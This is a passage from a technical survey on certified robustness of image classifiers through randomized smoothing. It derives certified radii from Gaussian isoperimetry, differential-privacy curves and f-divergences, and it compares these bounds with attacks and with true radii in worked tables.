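Taking the worst function separately at each point of the line loses nothing, even though f is fixed, because the same half-space is the worst function at every point. As the noise moves towards the boundary of this half-space, Φ⁻¹(p) falls at the full rate of 1/σ throughout. For other classifiers it falls more slowly on average. In the earlier example of a class that occupies the interval from −2 to 2, with σ = 1, Φ⁻¹(p) falls from 1.69 to 0 over a distance of 2.00.

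Levine and colleagues proved the Lipschitz bound without taking a gradient. They replaced the score h(u) with a coin toss that gives 1 with probability h(u) and 0 otherwise. The average of the toss under the noise is still p(x). Because the toss is a random classifier with two classes, Cohen and colleagues' form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to it. The lemma bounds p(x + δ) for every x and every δ, which is equivalent to saying that Φ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. This proof compares x and x + δ directly, whereas the gradient proof gets the same inequality by adding up small steps between them.

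### Why Φ⁻¹ is the right scale

For a two-class linear classifier, applying Φ⁻¹ to the top class's share of the votes, p_A, gives the distance to the decision boundary in standard deviations of the noise. For other classifiers, the theorem guarantees only that Φ⁻¹(p_A) is no greater than the distance, in the same units, to the nearest input where the smoothed classifier's answer changes.

Other scales do worse, including log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), a natural place to look for a Lipschitz constant because neural networks usually work with it. The table gives the steepest possible slope on each scale, as a multiple of 1/σ.

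| Scale | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.0034 |
| Log-odds | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.95 | 2.69 | 3.37 |
| Φ⁻¹(p) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest case. On the scale of p, the steepest case is p = ½, so the constant is far larger than needed for confident votes. On the log-odds scale, the maximum slope grows without bound as p approaches 1, so no finite constant exists. Φ⁻¹ is the only scale, up to stretching or shifting, on which the maximum slope is the same at every p.

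### What a limit on the whole function says about accuracy

The certificate applies to one input, but the slope limit holds everywhere, so it also limits how much g's vote shares can differ between two images a given distance apart. If "panda" has 99% of the votes at one image and 1% at another, Φ⁻¹(p) differs by 4.65 between them, so the images must be at least 4.65σ apart. This is true for every base classifier, however well trained.

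Two images cannot receive such opposite votes if they are closer than 1.16 with σ = 0.25, or closer than 4.65 with σ = 1.00. More noise also lowers accuracy by forcing the vote to change gradually between images of different classes.

Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant face a similar restriction, but their constant comes from their layers. Brau and colleagues describe how to build such networks from layers that each have a constant of at most 1, so that the whole network does too. A single pass then gives both the prediction and a certificate with no chance of error. For an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a bound too large to be useful, whereas smoothing's constant depends only on the noise and is the same for every network.

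Since p has a gradient even where f jumps, an attacker can follow it. Using the formula for ∇p, the attacker can estimate the gradient from votes alone by multiplying each noise vector by 1 or 0, depending on the vote, averaging the results and dividing by σ². Salman and colleagues found this attack quite weak and suspected that the estimate was too noisy. A rough calculation supports this. For a 224 × 224 colour image with an evenly split vote, the random error from 128 noisy copies is about 24/σ long, while the true gradient is at most 0.40/σ long. They had more success attacking the average of the network's scores, whose gradient they could compute by backpropagation. Training on adversarial examples from this second attack raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% with the same network design.

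### Scores against votes

Salman and colleagues attacked the classifier that averages scores but certified the one that counts votes. The slope limit applies to both, since it only requires h to lie between 0 and 1, but either one can have the larger radius. In the table, a network with two classes gives "panda" different scores on noisy copies of one image. A copy counts as a vote for "panda" if its score is above ½. All radii are in units of σ and assume exact probabilities.

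| "Panda" score on the noisy copies | Average score | Votes | Radius from the average | Radius from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on all | 0.70 | 100% | 0.52 | infinite |
| 0.9 on 80%, 0.2 on 20% | 0.76 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 on 55%, 0.45 on 45% | 0.725 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 on 45%, 0.45 on 55% | 0.675 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.13 for "gibbon" |

Voting gives a larger radius when the network assigns the same class a moderate probability, such as 0.7, on most noisy copies, because each vote rounds that probability up to 1. Averaging gives a larger radius when the network's probability for the class is near 1 on some copies and the classes are nearly tied on the others. The two methods predict different classes in the last row, but both certificates are still valid because each covers its own classifier.

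The first row shows how much the average leaves out. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* gives a similar example, in which every noisy copy has a score of 0.55. The average certifies only 0.13σ, because the worst function with that average scores 1 on a half-space and 0 elsewhere. But if every noisy copy scores 0.55, the score is 0.55 almost everywhere, so the prediction can never change.

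To recover this information, *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* applies the bound to each score level separately. As in the PixelDP proof, the average score is the area under the curve of P(h > t) for t from 0 to 1. Each P(h > t) is the probability of a set of points, so moving from x to x + δ can lower it no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(h > t)) − ‖δ‖/σ). Integrating these bounds over t gives a lower bound on the average score at x + δ. The worst-case function now decreases in steps along δ.

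In the second row, the score is at least 0.2 on every copy and reaches 0.9 on 80% of them. At distance r, the average is therefore at least

0.2 + 0.7 × Φ(0.84 − r/σ),

which stays above ½ up to r = 1.02σ. This is more than either the average or the votes certify. For the third row, the same method gives 1.41σ, and for the fourth 1.16σ.

Estimating the probabilities from samples reduces this advantage. The method needs a lower bound on P(h > t) for every t at once, and with 100,000 copies and an allowed error probability of one in a thousand, the standard bound subtracts 0.006 from each probability. The radius in the third row drops from 1.41σ to about 1.07σ. Even if every copy had a score of 1, the method could certify only 2.50σ, compared with 3.81σ for a unanimous vote. Counting votes is therefore still better for nearly unanimous images.

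Average scores can certify confidence as well as the class. If the average score for "panda" is 0.9, it stays above 0.7 for every perturbation shorter than (1.28 − 0.52)σ = 0.76σ. A vote cannot guarantee this, because a noisy copy with a score of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99.

### Scores that are not class probabilities

Levine and colleagues wanted to protect saliency maps, which score how much each colour value in an image influenced the network's answer. An attacker can change such a map drastically without changing the predicted class. They averaged the map over noisy copies of the image and asked which of its largest entries would stay among the largest under attack.

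The averages of two entries in a map can add up to more than 1, unlike the probabilities of two classes. The formula for R still works because the slope limit applies to each entry separately. Entries with averages of 0.9 and 0.8 keep their order up to a distance of (σ/2)(1.28 − 0.84) = 0.22σ.

One can certify an overlap from such comparisons. Suppose the seven largest entries are certain to stay ahead of everything from 13th place down. Then at least seven of the top ten must remain in the top ten. If only six remained, there would be four newcomers from below 10th place, at least one of them from 14th or lower. The original top seven would all be ahead of that newcomer and so also in the top ten, which contradicts the assumption that only six remained.

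In practice, the main obstacle was estimation error. With 50 noisy copies, a common choice for this kind of map, the bound for all 150,528 entries of an ImageNet image allows an error of 0.395 in each entry, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies the error falls to 0.031, but Levine and colleagues still found the certificates unsatisfactory. They obtained much better ones by setting the largest entries of each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. This is the same step as replacing scores with votes, and it also helps by widening the gaps between the averages.

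*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses the limit for networks that turn an image into a list of features instead of a class. Its score measures how similar the features of a noisy copy are to those of the clean image, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the average score is 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.5σ leaves a cosine similarity of at least 2Φ(1.28 − 0.5) − 1 = 0.57, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

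These results all allow the base score h to jump from 0 to 1, as the indicator of the worst-case half-space does. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) notes that if h cannot jump, it has a smaller slope after smoothing.

### Older forms of the inequality

The expression φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) comes from Gaussian isoperimetry, the study of how small the boundary of a set with a given probability can be. Sudakov and Tsirelson, and independently Borell, solved this problem in the 1970s. Mossel and Neeman (2012) state the result in *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* as a lower bound of φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) on the boundary of any set with probability p under standard Gaussian noise, where the boundary is weighted by the noise density. Only half-spaces reach this minimum.

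The certificate needs an upper limit on the slope of p, whereas isoperimetry gives a lower limit on the whole boundary. The slope depends on the difference between the probability that enters the set and the probability that leaves it as the noise moves. The interval from −2 to 2 has a boundary of 0.108 but a slope of 0 at its centre. For a half-space with the same probability, both are 0.096. Among sets with the same probability, half-spaces have the smallest boundary and the steepest slope, so the same formula gives both limits.

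Isoperimetry by itself implies that even a base classifier f with few errors has errors near many noisy copies of an image. *Monotonicity of the Gaussian measure under Banaszczyk transforms* (2025) states that, with σ = 1, enlarging a set of probability p by a distance r in every direction raises its probability to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r). So if f misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of a point that f misclassifies. The certificate still guarantees that the vote over these copies changes slowly.

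The slope limit itself is a theorem of Bakry and Ledoux, which Mossel and Neeman quote for any function with values between 0 and 1. Their version shrinks the input by a factor e^(−t) and adds noise with standard deviation √(1 − e^(−2t)), and the slope of Φ⁻¹ of the average is then at most

e^(−t)/√(1 − e^(−2t)).

The factor e^(−t) in the numerator comes from shrinking the input. Without the shrinking, the bound is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise, which is the 2019 lemma. Salman and colleagues cite Stein for the gradient formula but none of this literature.

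Even the bound on distant points, the inequality behind the certificate, was in print 21 years before Cohen and colleagues applied the Neyman–Pearson lemma to classifiers. *Cheeger's isoperimetric problem for Gaussian mixtures* (Liehr, 2026) quotes it from a 1998 paper by Kuelbs and Li on shift inequalities. If a set has probability Φ(t) under standard Gaussian noise, its probability after moving a distance r is between Φ(t − r) and Φ(t + r), and only half-spaces perpendicular to the move reach either limit. Moving the set one way has the same effect as moving the noise the other way. With t = 1.28 and r = 1, the lower limit is 0.61, the smallest share that "panda" can keep in the example with σ = 1.

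## Why the earlier bounds were loose: privacy and divergences revisited, 2019 to 2026

With two classes, PixelDP certifies less than a third of the radius that the same votes support. Cohen and colleagues dropped PixelDP's name for the method because, as they explain in a footnote, their improved analysis "does not involve differential privacy". But the definition of differential privacy gives the Neyman–Pearson radius exactly if one calculates exactly how private Gaussian noise is, whereas PixelDP used an approximation.

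### The exact privacy of Gaussian noise

Lecuyer and colleagues took the link between noise and privacy from the standard formula for the Gaussian mechanism, which gives a sufficient amount of noise but not the smallest. Three months later, Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, published the exact relation. From here on, let μ = ‖δ‖/σ be the length of the perturbation in standard deviations of the noise. The noise satisfies the (ε, γ) inequality for a shift of this length if and only if γ is at least

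γ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

Let P₀ and P₁ again denote probabilities under the original and shifted noise. The inequality P₁(S) ≤ e^ε P₀(S) + γ must hold for every set S, so the smallest possible γ is the largest value of P₁(S) − e^ε P₀(S). This difference is largest when S contains exactly the points where the likelihood ratio exceeds e^ε. For Gaussian noise these points form a half-space, and the two terms of γ(ε) are its probabilities under the shifted and original noise, the second multiplied by e^ε.

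For μ = 1 and ε = 0.78, the exact allowance is γ = 0.17. The standard formula gives γ = 0.92, and an allowance that large on a probability leaves almost nothing to certify. Balle and Wang trace the excess to two steps in the formula's proof. The first drops the subtracted term, which raises γ to 0.39. The second replaces the remaining normal probability with a simpler exponential bound, which accounts for the rest of the increase.

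PixelDP's experiments had the same excess noise. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.05, the standard formula sets σ to 2.54 times the attack size L, but 1.33 times is enough. The networks classified images under nearly twice the noise that their privacy guarantee required.

Balle and Wang also show that the standard formula fails for large ε. In the formula, σ shrinks in proportion to 1/ε, but for γ below about one half, σ must be at least ‖δ‖/√(2ε). With γ = 0.05 and ε = 20, the formula would give σ = 0.127‖δ‖, but σ must be at least 0.158‖δ‖. The exact curve is valid for every ε.

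### From the curve to the certified radius

Now apply the privacy inequality to the event that f does not return "panda". This event has probability 1 − p_A at x, so at x + δ its probability is at most

e^ε (1 − p_A) + γ(ε).

Since this holds for every ε, we can choose the one that gives the smallest bound. The derivative of γ(ε) is −e^ε Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ), because the other terms cancel. The bound is therefore smallest when Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ) = 1 − p_A, which means

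ε = μΦ⁻¹(p_A) − μ²/2.

At this ε, the subtracted term in γ(ε) cancels e^ε (1 − p_A), and only Φ(μ − Φ⁻¹(p_A)) remains. The probability of "panda" at x + δ is therefore at least

1 − Φ(μ − Φ⁻¹(p_A)) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ),

exactly as in the Neyman–Pearson proof. The agreement is no accident, because the best e^ε is the likelihood ratio at the boundary of the worst half-space. Choosing ε does the work of choosing the threshold t in the lemma.

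With p_A = 0.9 and μ = 1, the best ε is 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.78, and e^ε is 2.18. The other classes then get at most 0.218 + 0.171 = 0.389 of the votes, which leaves "panda" with at least 61%, as before. With more than two classes, the same calculation for "gibbon", with its own ε, gives an upper bound of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + μ) on its share of the votes, and the two bounds together give R.

### Three losses in PixelDP's radius

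Unlike PixelDP's derivation, this one uses the exact curve, allows ε above 1, and bounds the votes against "panda" instead of the votes for it. The table shows the radius for two classes, as a multiple of σ, after each successive change.

| | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Bound only the votes against the top class | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
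| Also use the exact curve, with ε up to 1 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| Also allow any ε (Neyman–Pearson) | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |

The approximate formula for γ was the largest source of looseness at every p_A in the table. The limit on ε matters only for confident votes. At the edge of the two-class radius, where μ = Φ⁻¹(p_A), the best ε is R²/(2σ²), which is 0.82 for p_A = 0.9, 2.7 for p_A = 0.99 and 4.8 for p_A = 0.999. It passes 1 at a p_A of about 0.92.

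Bounding "panda" directly loses more than the second row suggests, because the approximate formula hides some of the effect. With the exact curve, the direct bound is (p_A − γ)/e^ε. In the example with p_A = 0.9 and μ = 1, its best value is 52%, at ε = 0, instead of 61%. The certified radius would be 1.05σ instead of 1.28σ, and it could never exceed 1.35σ. The factor e^ε does little harm to a probability of 10% and a lot to one of 90%. (If the top class has less than half the votes, the direct bound is the better one.)

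So the privacy literature contained everything needed for the tight radius by May 2018, nine months before Cohen and colleagues published it, but no one had yet put the exact curve into the robustness proof.

### Gaussian differential privacy

An (ε, γ) pair is a summary of how well one can tell two distributions apart. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proposed to keep the full description. Their trade-off curve gives, for every false-alarm rate a, the lowest rate of missed detections that any test can achieve. The Neyman–Pearson lemma says which test achieves it, and for two Gaussian clouds μ standard deviations apart the curve is

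G_μ(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ).

At a = 1 − p_A, the trade-off curve gives the lowest possible probability of "panda" at x + δ, so the whole curve gives the certificate for every value of p_A. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling apart its outputs on two neighbouring databases is at least as hard as telling apart the two Gaussians centred at x and x + δ.

Dong and colleagues relate ε and γ to the trade-off curve. On its graph, one (ε, γ) guarantee is a pair of straight lines that the curve cannot go below. Gaussian noise satisfies infinitely many such guarantees, one for each ε, and their lines together trace the whole curve. The table compares the curve for μ = 1 with the single pair ε = 1 and γ = 0.127, the smallest γ possible at that ε.

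| Lowest probability of "panda" at x + δ | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.7 | p_A = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the full curve | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| From one (ε, γ) pair | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The pair is nearly exact at p_A = 0.9 because one of its lines touches the curve near that point. Elsewhere it is loose by up to 11 points. For a given p_A and μ, the best ε is the one whose line touches the curve at that p_A.

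Dong and colleagues call the use of one or two parameters "premature summarization". They cite Blackwell's theorem that a procedure, possibly random, can turn one pair of distributions into another exactly when the second pair is at least as hard to tell apart at every false-alarm rate. In smoothing, the first pair is the Gaussian noise distributions centered at x and x + δ, the second is the distributions of votes at those points, and the procedure is the base classifier f. The trade-off curve therefore determines exactly which changes in the vote some base classifier could produce. Dong and colleagues prove that neither Rényi divergences nor a single (ε, γ) pair contains this much information.

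They wrote about databases, not classifiers. They built on an even older testing interpretation, which they credit to a 2010 paper by Wasserman and Zhou.

### Several noisy looks at one image

Lecuyer returned to the subject with a group at the University of British Columbia. Their paper, *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024), starts from any trade-off curve T that holds for perturbations up to a given length. The lowest probability the top class can have after the attack is T(1 − p_A), and the highest the runner-up can have is 1 − T(p_B). The prediction is safe if the first probability is larger than the second. Substituting G_μ for T and solving for the length gives the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

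On its own this is a new proof of a known result. Its use lies in composition, the rules for combining several private computations on the same data. Two Gaussian steps with parameters μ₁ and μ₂ together satisfy Gaussian differential privacy with √(μ₁² + μ₂²), even if the second step depends on the output of the first. For k noisy looks at an image with noise levels σ₁ to σ_k, the certified radius is therefore

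R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²)).

Two looks with σ = 0.71 each give the same radius as one look with σ = 0.5. Averaging two independent noisy copies would also give this radius, so letting the second look depend on the first does not reduce it.

Earlier attempts to adapt the noise to the input had a problem. If σ is computed from the image before noise is added, an attacker who changes the image can also change σ, and the ordinary formula does not cover that case. In the scheme of Lyu and colleagues, the second step adapts only to the noisy result of the first, so the composition rule accounts for any influence the attacker has.

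Lyu and colleagues look at the image twice to defend against L∞ attacks, which can change every colour value a little. The first look feeds a network that produces a mask, a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The second look sees the image multiplied by the mask. This removes the attacker's changes to the pixels that are masked out, so the second look needs less noise. If the mask keeps one ninth of the pixels, the largest possible L2 norm of an L∞ perturbation falls to a third, and a third of the noise is enough. An L2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into the pixels that remain, so masking does not improve the L2 radius, as they acknowledge.

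To test the idea, they pasted CIFAR-10 images onto larger, irrelevant backgrounds. The table gives the smoothed classifiers' accuracy on 200 unattacked test images, all at the same overall noise level of 0.5.

| Method | 32 × 32 (no background) | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 63.6% | 64.3% | 63.0% | 56.6% |
| One fixed mask for all images | 64.8% | 64.1% | 62.5% | 59.5% |
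| Adaptive mask | 64.0% | 66.0% | 69.9% | 69.8% |

The adaptive mask helps when an image contains irrelevant content to remove. In a task that involved detecting whether the mouth was slightly open in photographs of faces, it raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 79.3% against changes of about one step out of 255 per colour value. The gains on ordinary ImageNet images were small. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.5% against changes of a quarter of a step. The mask also increased the time needed to certify a CIFAR-10 image from 12 to 26 seconds. Lyu and colleagues designed the tasks that showed large improvements to reward adaptation, so ImageNet is probably a better guide to how the method performs elsewhere.

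### Which divergences give the tight radius

The Rényi bound has no approximate formula and no limit like ε ≤ 1, yet it still loses about a fifth of the radius. A more general framework explains the loss. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, wanted certificates for kinds of noise that earlier work had not covered. An f-divergence (the f here has nothing to do with the base classifier) takes a convex function ψ with ψ(1) = 0 and averages it over the likelihood ratios:

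D(q‖p) = Σ pᵢ ψ(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The choice ψ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ψ(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same event. The choice ψ(t) = t^α − 1 gives a quantity that determines the Rényi divergence of order α.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, restate the method as a small optimisation problem. The unknowns are the vote shares of the top class, the runner-up and all other classes combined after the attack. The goal is to find the smallest possible lead of the top class over the runner-up, given that the new shares are no further from the old ones, in each chosen divergence, than the two noise distributions are from each other. If that lead is not negative, the prediction is safe. The problem is convex, so a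 computer can solve it quickly, and it can include several divergences at once. Li and colleagues had in effect solved it by hand for one Rényi order at a time.

The answer depends on the divergence. For two classes, again as a multiple of σ:

| Divergence | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.80 | 2.35 |
| Rényi, best order | 0.20 | 1.03 | 1.91 | 2.58 |
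| Total variation | 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Hockey-stick, best order | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |

The total variation bound is nearly exact when the vote is close but loose when it is lopsided. The Kullback–Leibler bound is never exact, but it has a closed formula, which *CRFL* (2021) uses to certify models with noise added to their parameters rather than their inputs.

Only the last row reaches the tight radius. The hockey-stick divergence of order β, for β of 1 or more, is

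Σ max(qᵢ − βpᵢ, 0),

and its name comes from the graph of max(t − β, 0), which is flat and then bends upwards. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) notes that this divergence is the largest value of Q(S) − βP(S) over all tests S, and that the likelihood-ratio test attains it. With β = e^ε, it is the exact privacy curve γ(ε). Certifying with hockey-stick divergences is therefore the same calculation as the exact privacy argument, and both are the Neyman–Pearson lemma in another form.

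However, no single order β is enough for every vote p_A. For p_A = 0.9, the best β at the edge of the radius is 2.27. At p_A = 0.99, the same β certifies only 1.81σ, and reaching 2.33σ requires β = 15. Privacy accounting has the same problem. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) points out that one (ε, γ) pair bounds the divergence at only one order, while tight accounting needs bounds at all orders.

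A Rényi divergence cannot do the same. Every f-divergence is a weighted total of hockey-stick divergences over all orders β, and a limit on the total lets some orders exceed their own limits if others stay below theirs. For example, Rényi order 2 gives every β the same weight, and at a perturbation of 1.01σ its limit just permits a vote of 90% to 10% to become an even split. No classifier can produce this change, because at β = 2.27 the hockey-stick divergence between the two votes is 0.27, while that between the two clouds is only 0.17. The total still stays within its limit because at β = 5 and above the divergence between the votes is zero, whereas the clouds still differ. Other Rényi orders change the weights, but each still limits only one total.

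Rose and Oprea prove that if one pair of distributions is no further apart than another in every hockey-stick divergence, it is no further apart in any f-divergence. Adding Rényi or Kullback–Leibler constraints to the full hockey-stick family therefore cannot enlarge the certified radius.

This applies to certificates computed from the class probabilities. Ettedgui and colleagues write that the 2020 framework can also use the full distribution of the network's outputs, which gave slightly better certificates than existing methods.

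### What Rényi divergence is still good for

In *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (June 2019), Pinot, Yger and colleagues extended the definition of robustness to classifiers with random outputs. They observed that the extended definition has much in common with Rényi differential privacy, which limits the Rényi divergence between output distributions, and argued that results from one field could be used in the other.

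A limit of this kind bounds the risk of a classifier that answers from a single noisy draw, for which no certified radius exists. If such a classifier errs with probability q at x, and the Rényi divergence of order α between the two clouds is D, then at x + δ it errs with probability at most

(e^D q)^((α−1)/α).

For an error rate of 10% and a perturbation of half a standard deviation, the best Rényi order is about 4.3, which gives a bound of 26%. The exact curve gives 22%, so the Rényi bound is again valid but loose.

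Rényi divergences have the advantage of adding up across independent sources of noise, whatever the kinds of noise. When every step is Gaussian, the μ values combine just as easily. But for mixed noise, trade-off curves and hockey-stick divergences have to be worked out case by case, often numerically, and privacy accounting software exists largely for this purpose.

### Privacy accounting for poisoned training data

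Work in 2026 has applied these methods to attackers who alter training data, where one often has to combine several kinds of randomness. Rose and Oprea train each network on a random sample of the training set with noise added, and take a vote over the networks. An attacker may change a limited number of training images, each by a limited amount. In some of the experiments, the attacker may also change the test image.

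Suppose an attacker moves 1% of the 60,000 MNIST training images by an L2 distance of 1 each, and the noise level is 0.5. If every network trained on the full noisy set, the total shift would be √600/0.5 = 49 standard deviations, and nothing could be certified. If each network instead trains on 100 images drawn at random, it receives one altered image on average. It receives none 37% of the time, in which case the attack doesn't affect it. Averaging the total variation over the possible numbers of altered images gives a bound of 0.48, so a class with more than 98% of the votes is safe. Hockey-stick divergences of higher order can improve on this bound.

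In tests on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, the attacker could alter the test image as well as training images. An earlier method, which adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set, certified nothing useful when more than 0.5% of the training images were altered. The new method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% at 2%. It needed votes from 10,000 trained networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

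Rose and Oprea also describe the approach of Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. The approach connects the hypothesis-testing certificate to privacy profiles, which give the smallest γ for every ε. This connection makes it possible to analyse training procedures that add noise at every step. Neyman–Pearson certification had been hard to apply to such procedures because the likelihood ratio of the combined noise is too complicated to write down.

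## How much robustness the certificate misses in trained networks

The certified radius R is smaller than the true radius for any two-class network with a curved boundary, but nobody can compute the true radius of a smoothed ImageNet network to measure the gap. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the true radius, and further measurements of f can sometimes certify a radius larger than R.

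### Attacks just outside the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier (σ = 0.25). They certified a radius R for each correctly classified image, with a permitted error of 1%, then searched for a perturbation that changed the classifier's prediction. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%.

Each successful attack puts an upper bound on the true radius. For 53% of the images, the true radius is below 2R, so the certificate covers more than half of it, and for 17% it covers more than two thirds. No other method could certify 2R for those 53%, even using complete information about f.

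A failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because a better attack might have found one. This attack took 20 steps of length 0.1, averaging the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies at each step. It could therefore move an image by at most 2.0, just enough to reach the edge of the search region for the most robust images, whose R is about 0.98. The attack also maximised the average loss over the noisy copies, but changing g's output requires changing votes. It could raise the loss without changing any votes, by making the network more confident on copies it already misclassified. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and leave effective attacks on smoothed classifiers to other work.

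Sampling also accounts for part of the gap, since it lowers R most when the vote is nearly unanimous. If such an image has a true radius of 2R, the formula accounts for only part of the difference.

### A ball instead of a half-space

The interval example had a gap of 0.31 in one dimension, but the gap can be far larger in many dimensions. Suppose f returns "panda" inside a ball centred at x and "gibbon" everywhere else. If σ = 1, d = 3,072 (the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image), and the ball is sized so that p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is 2.33.

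To find the true radius we need the size of the ball. The squared length of the noise, ‖z‖², is a sum of d squared standard normal draws, so it has a chi-square distribution with mean d and variance 2d. For large d this is close to a normal distribution. The ball has to contain 99% of the noise, so its radius ρ satisfies

ρ² ≈ d + 2.33√(2d) = 3,072 + 182 = 3,254,

which gives ρ ≈ 57.0. A typical noise vector has length 55.4, so the ball reaches only 3% further than that.

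Now move the input by a distance r. The squared distance of a noisy copy from the centre of the ball becomes

‖z + δ‖² = ‖z‖² + 2z·δ + r².

The middle term averages zero, so the move raises the average squared distance by only r². "Panda" keeps half the votes until this average reaches ρ²:

d + r² ≈ d + 182, so r ≈ √182 = 13.5.

Using the exact chi-square distributions changes the result slightly, to 13.64. The smoothed classifier's answer therefore holds for almost six times the certified radius.

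| Distance moved | 0 | 2.33 | 5 | 10 | 13.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "panda", ball | 99% | 98.8% | 97.7% | 85% | 50% |
| Share of "panda", half-space | 99% | 50% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

A move of length r along δ reduces the half-space's margin from 2.33 to 2.33 − r. The ball has a margin of 182, measured in squared length, which the same move reduces by r². Short moves hardly affect the vote for the ball because nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to δ, and moving along δ doesn't change that part.

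In general the true radius for a ball is about

σ (2d)^(1/4) √(Φ⁻¹(p_A)),

which grows with the dimension, while R does not. With σ = 1 and p_A = 0.99:

| Dimension | 1 (interval) | 784 (MNIST) | 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 150,528 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| True radius | 2.58 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 35.8 |

For the ball, the true radius at ImageNet's dimension would be 15 times R. In the attack test, the network's true radius was below 2R for more than half of the images, so the ball is a poor model of how the network behaves around those images and only shows how large the gap can get.

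### Signs of a gap in real networks

Ettedgui and colleagues also looked for a gap, without attacking the classifier, for smoothing with noise drawn uniformly from an L2 ball instead of Gaussian noise. They first studied cone-shaped regions and found that the certificate misses more robustness as the boundary curves more sharply, and can miss nearly all of it for sharp cones in high dimension.

They then showed that if the certificate is exact at an image, the top class's share of the votes must fall when the noise radius grows slightly. They tested this condition on CIFAR-10 by increasing the noise radius by 0.05 for three networks, trained at radii of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The share rose for 41% to 42% of the images, so the certificate cannot be exact at those images. The test does not measure how much robustness the certificate misses, and the certificate may also be inexact at images that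 pass.

### How extra knowledge gets past Theorem 2

Theorem 2 limits only certificates based solely on p_A and p_B. Each additional measurement rules out some of the classifiers consistent with the earlier ones, so the certificate has to cover only those that remain.

In the ball example, one more measurement is enough to rule out the half-space. When the noise level rises by 5%, from 1 to 1.05, "panda" still gets 98.7% of the votes with the half-space but only 7% with the ball, because most of the noise now lands outside the ball. A drop this large shows that f is not the half-space classifier and that R is too small. A network that keeps most of its votes under 5% more noise is not surrounded by such a ball.

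Researchers have tried using three kinds of extra information: the gradient of the smoothed function, the class probabilities under a second noise distribution, and a Lipschitz constant for f itself.

### The gradient of the smoothed function

In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues computed certificates from p_A and its gradient at x. They also proved that under Gaussian noise the smoothed function equals its Taylor series everywhere, so its derivatives at x determine the function. Someone who knew all of them could certify the exact region where the top class keeps a majority.

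The first derivative alone adds much less. For two classes, it adds the most when the gradient is zero, because a steeper gradient allows the vote to fall faster. The worst classifier then predicts "gibbon" on both sides of an interval along δ, and we can compute the radius as in the interval example.

| Radius ÷ σ | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From p_A alone | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
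| From p_A and a zero gradient | 0.68 | 1.64 | 2.58 | 3.29 |

Using the gradient can more than double the certified radius when the vote is close, but such radii are small to begin with. It adds 6% to 11% when the vote is confident. Around the centre of the ball, the gradient is exactly zero, yet using it only raises the certificate from 2.33 to 2.58, far from 13.6.

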